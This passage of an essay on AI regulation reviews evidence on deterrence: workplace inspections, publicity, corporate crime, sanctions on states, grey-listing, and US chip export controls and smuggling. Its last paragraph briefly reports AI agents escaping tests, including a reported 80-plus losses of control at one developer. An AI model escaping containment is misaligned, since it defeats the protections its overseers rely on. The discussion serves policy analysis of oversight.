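For these reasons, the quick inspection of Boeing's door panels and the EU's stress tests are better examples for AI than the long shutdowns. Governments could send inspectors to the handful of frontier developers within days and stop only the models with the fault, leaving most in use. The inspections would need to cover internal systems as well as products. Inspectors could not reach developers abroad unless those developers' governments joined in, as aviation regulators did in 2019 because the same aircraft was flying in their own airspace.

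## What measured studies show about deterring firms and states

If inspectors visited every frontier developer after an accident to look for a shared fault, their visits might also make the companies more careful. Economists have measured this effect of inspections in ordinary workplaces, using evidence unusually close to that of a real experiment.

### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random from businesses in dangerous industries, so researchers can estimate the effect of an inspection by comparing inspected businesses with similar ones that weren't chosen. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 matched ones that the agency could have inspected but didn't. Levine (2012) told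 a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

All the businesses were single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the study (2012). A frontier developer works at many sites, and its most dangerous work happens on computers, where an inspector can't spot a hazard by walking around. Inspectors can fine a company, explain the rules and point out a danger nobody had noticed, so the study also can't show how much of the improvement came from fear of a penalty.

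The result still favours random visits for AI, because a company that knows when its annual audit is due can tidy up beforehand.

### One press release against 210 inspections

An inspection programme deters much more if it also changes how companies it doesn't inspect behave. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations when the penalty was at least $40,000. A factory fined $41,000 might therefore appear in the local newspaper, while a very similar one fined $39,000 didn't.

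In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to study other facilities, whose owners could read about the offender. These facilities broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. Talking Biz News put that improvement at 73%.

The study's main weakness is that OSHA sees violations only at the sites it inspects, and a press release might change which sites it inspects. If workers respond to the news by complaining about the worst employers, inspectors will visit worse sites and the study will underestimate the improvement. If the agency relaxes and visits safer sites, the study will overestimate it. Johnson sets out this problem formally in an appendix. The fall in injuries makes the result more believable, because injuries happen whether or not OSHA inspects a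 site.

Employers seem to have feared their workers' reactions most. Johnson told the American Economic Association that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. Frontier developers have few unions, but they depend on a small number of researchers who could find another job within days, so bad publicity about safety could hurt them by driving researchers away.

Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack, which is the kind of response Johnson's study would lead us to expect. But the attack was already international news. Publicity may have worked well on the employers OSHA regulates because most of their violations had previously gone unnoticed. A press release about a frontier developer would add much less.

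### Combining studies of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime in general, not just workplace safety. It grouped the results by whether authorities used laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, or a combination of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policies significantly deterred companies, and they didn't do so consistently.

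Combinations of measures did better than single measures. Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that this supports responsive regulation, the approach behind the enforcement ladder. On that view, prison might help as the ladder's top step even if it does little alone.

This is weaker evidence against severe penalties than it first appears. The 80 results are split among four groups, an average of 20 in each, and separating studies of companies from studies of individuals would make the groups smaller still. With so few results, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The studies also cover very different offences, and Schell-Busey and colleagues ask researchers to define "corporate crime" more clearly. The evaluation organisation 3ie has low confidence in the review.

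John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called the work diligent and was impressed by how many useful studies it had found, but he thought they had limits for most of the tests. His caution is more persuasive because he helped invent responsive regulation and so had good reason to welcome the result.

### Certainty and severity

On ordinary crime, the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Longer sentences add little, partly because many offenders don't know what the sentences are. These findings don't support the simple model of deterrence, in which doubling a sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction.

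One likely explanation is that getting caught is itself much of the punishment. A person who is arrested may lose a job, a marriage and a reputation even if the sentence is short, and executives have more to lose in this way than most burglars do.

Nagin's review is mainly about crimes such as burglary and robbery, so it may not apply to the leaders of an AI company, whose lawyers can tell them what sentence they face. The research on severity mostly compares long sentences with longer ones. Raising a sentence from 10 years to 20 may change little, but replacing a company fine with even six months in prison might frighten an executive a great deal. The evidence is therefore a good argument against 20-year terms but not against short ones.

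### Asking managers what they would do

Governments can't randomly assign prison terms to executives, so criminologists have asked people about hypothetical crimes instead. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short stories in which a manager could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break pollution limits. They varied details such as the manager's chance of getting caught, and asked readers how likely they would be to commit the offense themselves.

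Respondents who thought an act was deeply immoral said they wouldn't do it, whatever the penalty, but the threat of punishment influenced those with weaker objections. Threats might therefore be more useful in AI than in bribery, since executives who delay a safety fix often see it as a business judgment rather than a moral question.

The obvious weakness is that nobody's career depended on the answers. Refusing a bribe in a questionnaire is much easier than delaying a launch when a rival is about to release a better model.

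### Polls on penalties for AI companies

Public support could make a severe penalty easier to pass and to defend as legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the penalty would work. Poll results on AI penalties also depend heavily on wording. During the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found majority support for the bill. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, more respondents were against it than for it. The Chamber's question included warnings that small startups could face huge fines and that companies might leave the state. Neither poll measured support for sending executives to prison.

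### How often sanctions change a country's behaviour

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success in studies of sanctions on countries. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled the most widely used dataset, which covers 174 case studies, in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a partial victory (3) to which sanctions made a substantial contribution (3) qualifies.

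By this measure, sanctions succeed about a third of the time. They succeed more often when the demand is modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and less often when it threatens something the target's leaders consider essential. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer describes these standards as "tolerant".

The political scientist Robert Pape thought they were far too tolerant. An earlier edition had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, as The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* recounts. Pape accepted only five of the 40. The table shows how the success rate falls with each of his successive objections.

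| Change to the count | Successes left out of 115 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer's original count | 40 | 35% |
| Remove 18 cases that force decided | 22 | 19% |
| Remove 8 in which the target never made the concession | 14 | 12% |
| Remove 6 that were not really sanctions, such as trade disputes | 8 | 7% |
| Remove 3 with unclear causes | 5 | 4% |

The biggest drop comes from cases that also involved military force. Pape was right to exclude these cases because he wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war. Hufbauer and colleagues had reason to include them because they were studying whether sanctions helped, and sanctions can help an army win. For AI, Pape's version is usually more relevant, since governments would be considering sanctions as a way to avoid bombing a data centre.

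Sometimes nobody can know whether sanctions would have worked. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, some economists expected sanctions to force it to withdraw within a year, but the US and its allies went to war before the year was up.

### Threats that succeed before anyone imposes sanctions

Both counts mostly cover sanctions that governments imposed. Many countries will give in to a credible threat before sanctions begin, so the ones that are sanctioned will be the most stubborn. Later researchers therefore collected data on threats as well, and found that many disputes end before any sanctions are imposed.

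Suppose an alliance threatens 100 countries with sanctions if they host a banned AI project. Seventy never start one. The alliance sanctions the 30 that do, and ten of those then stop. A researcher who studied only the imposed sanctions would find ten successes in 30, or 33%, even though 80 of the 100 countries end up without a project.

But 80% is too high if 50 of the countries never wanted a project. Of the 50 that did, the threat stopped 20 and the sanctions stopped 10, a success rate of 60%. The same events can therefore support a rate of 33%, 60% or 80%. The 60% figure is the most useful, but calculating it requires knowing which governments secretly wanted a project.

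### The nuclear programmes that never started

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on countries seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that sanctions since then had failed to stop programmes already under way but had deterred other countries from starting them. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so over the next three decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

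The threat of sanctions worked best on countries that relied on the United States for money or protection. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) adds that it could stop even an existing nuclear programme if the country was dependent and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure, but Pakistan didn't. Washington weakened its threat in the 1980s by resuming aid to Pakistan because it needed the country's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

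Reviewers of Miller's later book, in an ISSF roundtable, found the argument convincing. But much else changed over the same decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and countries that depend on the US often have an American promise of defence, so they have less need for a bomb. With only about a dozen programmes to study, it is hard to separate the effect of feared sanctions from that of an alliance.

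If Miller is right, governments should threaten AI sanctions before a country has a frontier developer, and the threat would probably work on countries that need American chips. It would be much less likely to stop China, which already has several frontier developers and isn't an American ally.

### What a place on the grey list costs

Governments can also put pressure on a country by publicly identifying it as badly regulated. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their rules. Banks and investors become more cautious about listed countries, although the FATF doesn't order anyone to stop doing business with them. A country can leave the list by completing an agreed set of reforms.

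International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning to account for other differences between countries. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, they estimated that a listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $7.6 billion for a country with a GDP of $100 billion.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, reports a smaller effect. It estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million per quarter for the same country. If that continued for a year, the loss would be at most $2.6 billion.

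Investors can see a bad FATF evaluation coming and may leave months before the announcement, so comparing the weeks before and after it can miss part of the damage. Countries also tend to have other troubles when the FATF lists them, which can make the damage from the listing look too large.

Both estimates measure the economic harm a listing causes, not whether it reduces money laundering. A government might pass the required laws and barely enforce them. Certifying countries' AI regulation could likewise cause economic harm and produce well-written laws without much changing how a developer operates.

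The FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although its 2016 evaluation found serious gaps in US rules on disclosing who owns companies. An AI grey list that left out the US would cover few of the leading developers.

### Chip controls as the closest AI case

US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are the closest thing to sanctions over AI development, but their purpose is to preserve a military and technological lead. China couldn't end them by adopting safety rules, so they can work only by making the chips harder to get.

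In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chip exports, which the Trump administration never enforced. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The bureau now reviews these exports case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In November it tightened the controls again.

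### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

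CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave an earlier, even less certain estimate for 2024 alone, ranging from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

Trade records provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers lying to Malaysian customs would produce such a gap. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might also produce a gap, but probably not one of more than $3 billion.

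*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced other routes through purchases by Chinese universities and through companies with obscure owners. The best known of these companies is Megaspeed, based in Singapore, which bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked on the chips in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

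Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after reports of banned chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia sells the chips and would lose business under stricter rules, so its view deserves less weight than the trade data.

Smugglers already face up to 20 years in prison under American law, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, an enormous trade continues despite the penalty, as one would expect from Nagin's review when few offenders are caught. The penalty may still have kept the trade from growing larger.

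### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in foreign data centres. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that rented computing power alone would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

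The US moved to close this route on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

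The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked sites as one, so owners can't avoid the limit by dividing chips among them. Running at half speed, 760 H100s would need only about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. So even if the rule is strict enough to protect an American lead, it may be too loose for people who fear superintelligence.

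The rule also puts pressure on other countries. The US now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

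This is already a threat of sanctions on jurisdictions for what they permit. It is likely to work against Malaysia or Singapore, whose data centre industries depend heavily on American chips. Its legitimacy is more doubtful, because the rule doesn't define how much evasion a government must tolerate, and honest businesses in all five countries now need licences that their American-owned competitors can avoid.

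Nobody can measure the rule's effect yet, because it had been in force for only 16 days by early December. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* instead models the ratio of US to Chinese computing power under two policies. The first lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The second strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
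|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, China's own factories matter more than American enforcement. Strict controls with fast Chinese production leave the same gap as loose controls with slow production. Controls also give China a stronger reason to build those factories, so a policy that looks successful in 2027 could later help undermine itself. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict and loose controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

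Chinese production is still far behind. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Why the gap between models doesn't measure the controls

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public American models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

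This lag has several causes. Besides the chip controls, Ahmed points to the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies may also have pulled ahead because they had more money or made better use of AI in research. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how good Chinese models would be without them, which can't be observed.

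The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. If nothing else mattered, a country with one-sixth of its rival's computing power would therefore trail by about 20 months. Chinese models trail by much less. Distillation and published research probably help them catch up, and a developer can concentrate its chips on one important model even when its country has few.

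So the size of the lag doesn't prove that the controls failed or succeeded. Even if the lag is small, Chinese models might have been level or ahead without the controls, and a growing lag might come from the distillation crackdown or from faster progress in America.

Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the chip controls make AI safer. A Chinese developer with fewer chips might spend less on testing to keep up, which the controls were not designed to prevent, and the resulting model could be weaker but more dangerous.

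### Catastrophes are too rare to count

The California researchers could learn a lot from 818 workplaces because injuries are common. If a frontier developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and inspections halved that risk, researchers would need about 47,000 years of company records with inspections, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten developers would take more than 9,000 years to produce those records.

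The research on states has the same difficulty. Most of the disputes in Hufbauer's data are about matters that governments could lose without serious harm. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its survival might endure far more pressure than one arguing over a prisoner. Even the nuclear programmes Miller studied were mostly years away from a weapon.

Researchers could study smaller failures instead, but the precautions that prevent those may not prevent large ones. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, company officials were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. The crew had been good at preventing falls and crushed fingers, but preventing a blowout requires different precautions.

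Escapes by AI agents are probably a better guide than workplace injuries, because an agent that gets out of a test has already defeated some of the protections that would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. Escapes are also common enough to measure, since OpenAI alone reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. But a developer can record fewer escapes either by containing its agents better or by checking its logs less often, and only an outside inspector could tell which it had done.
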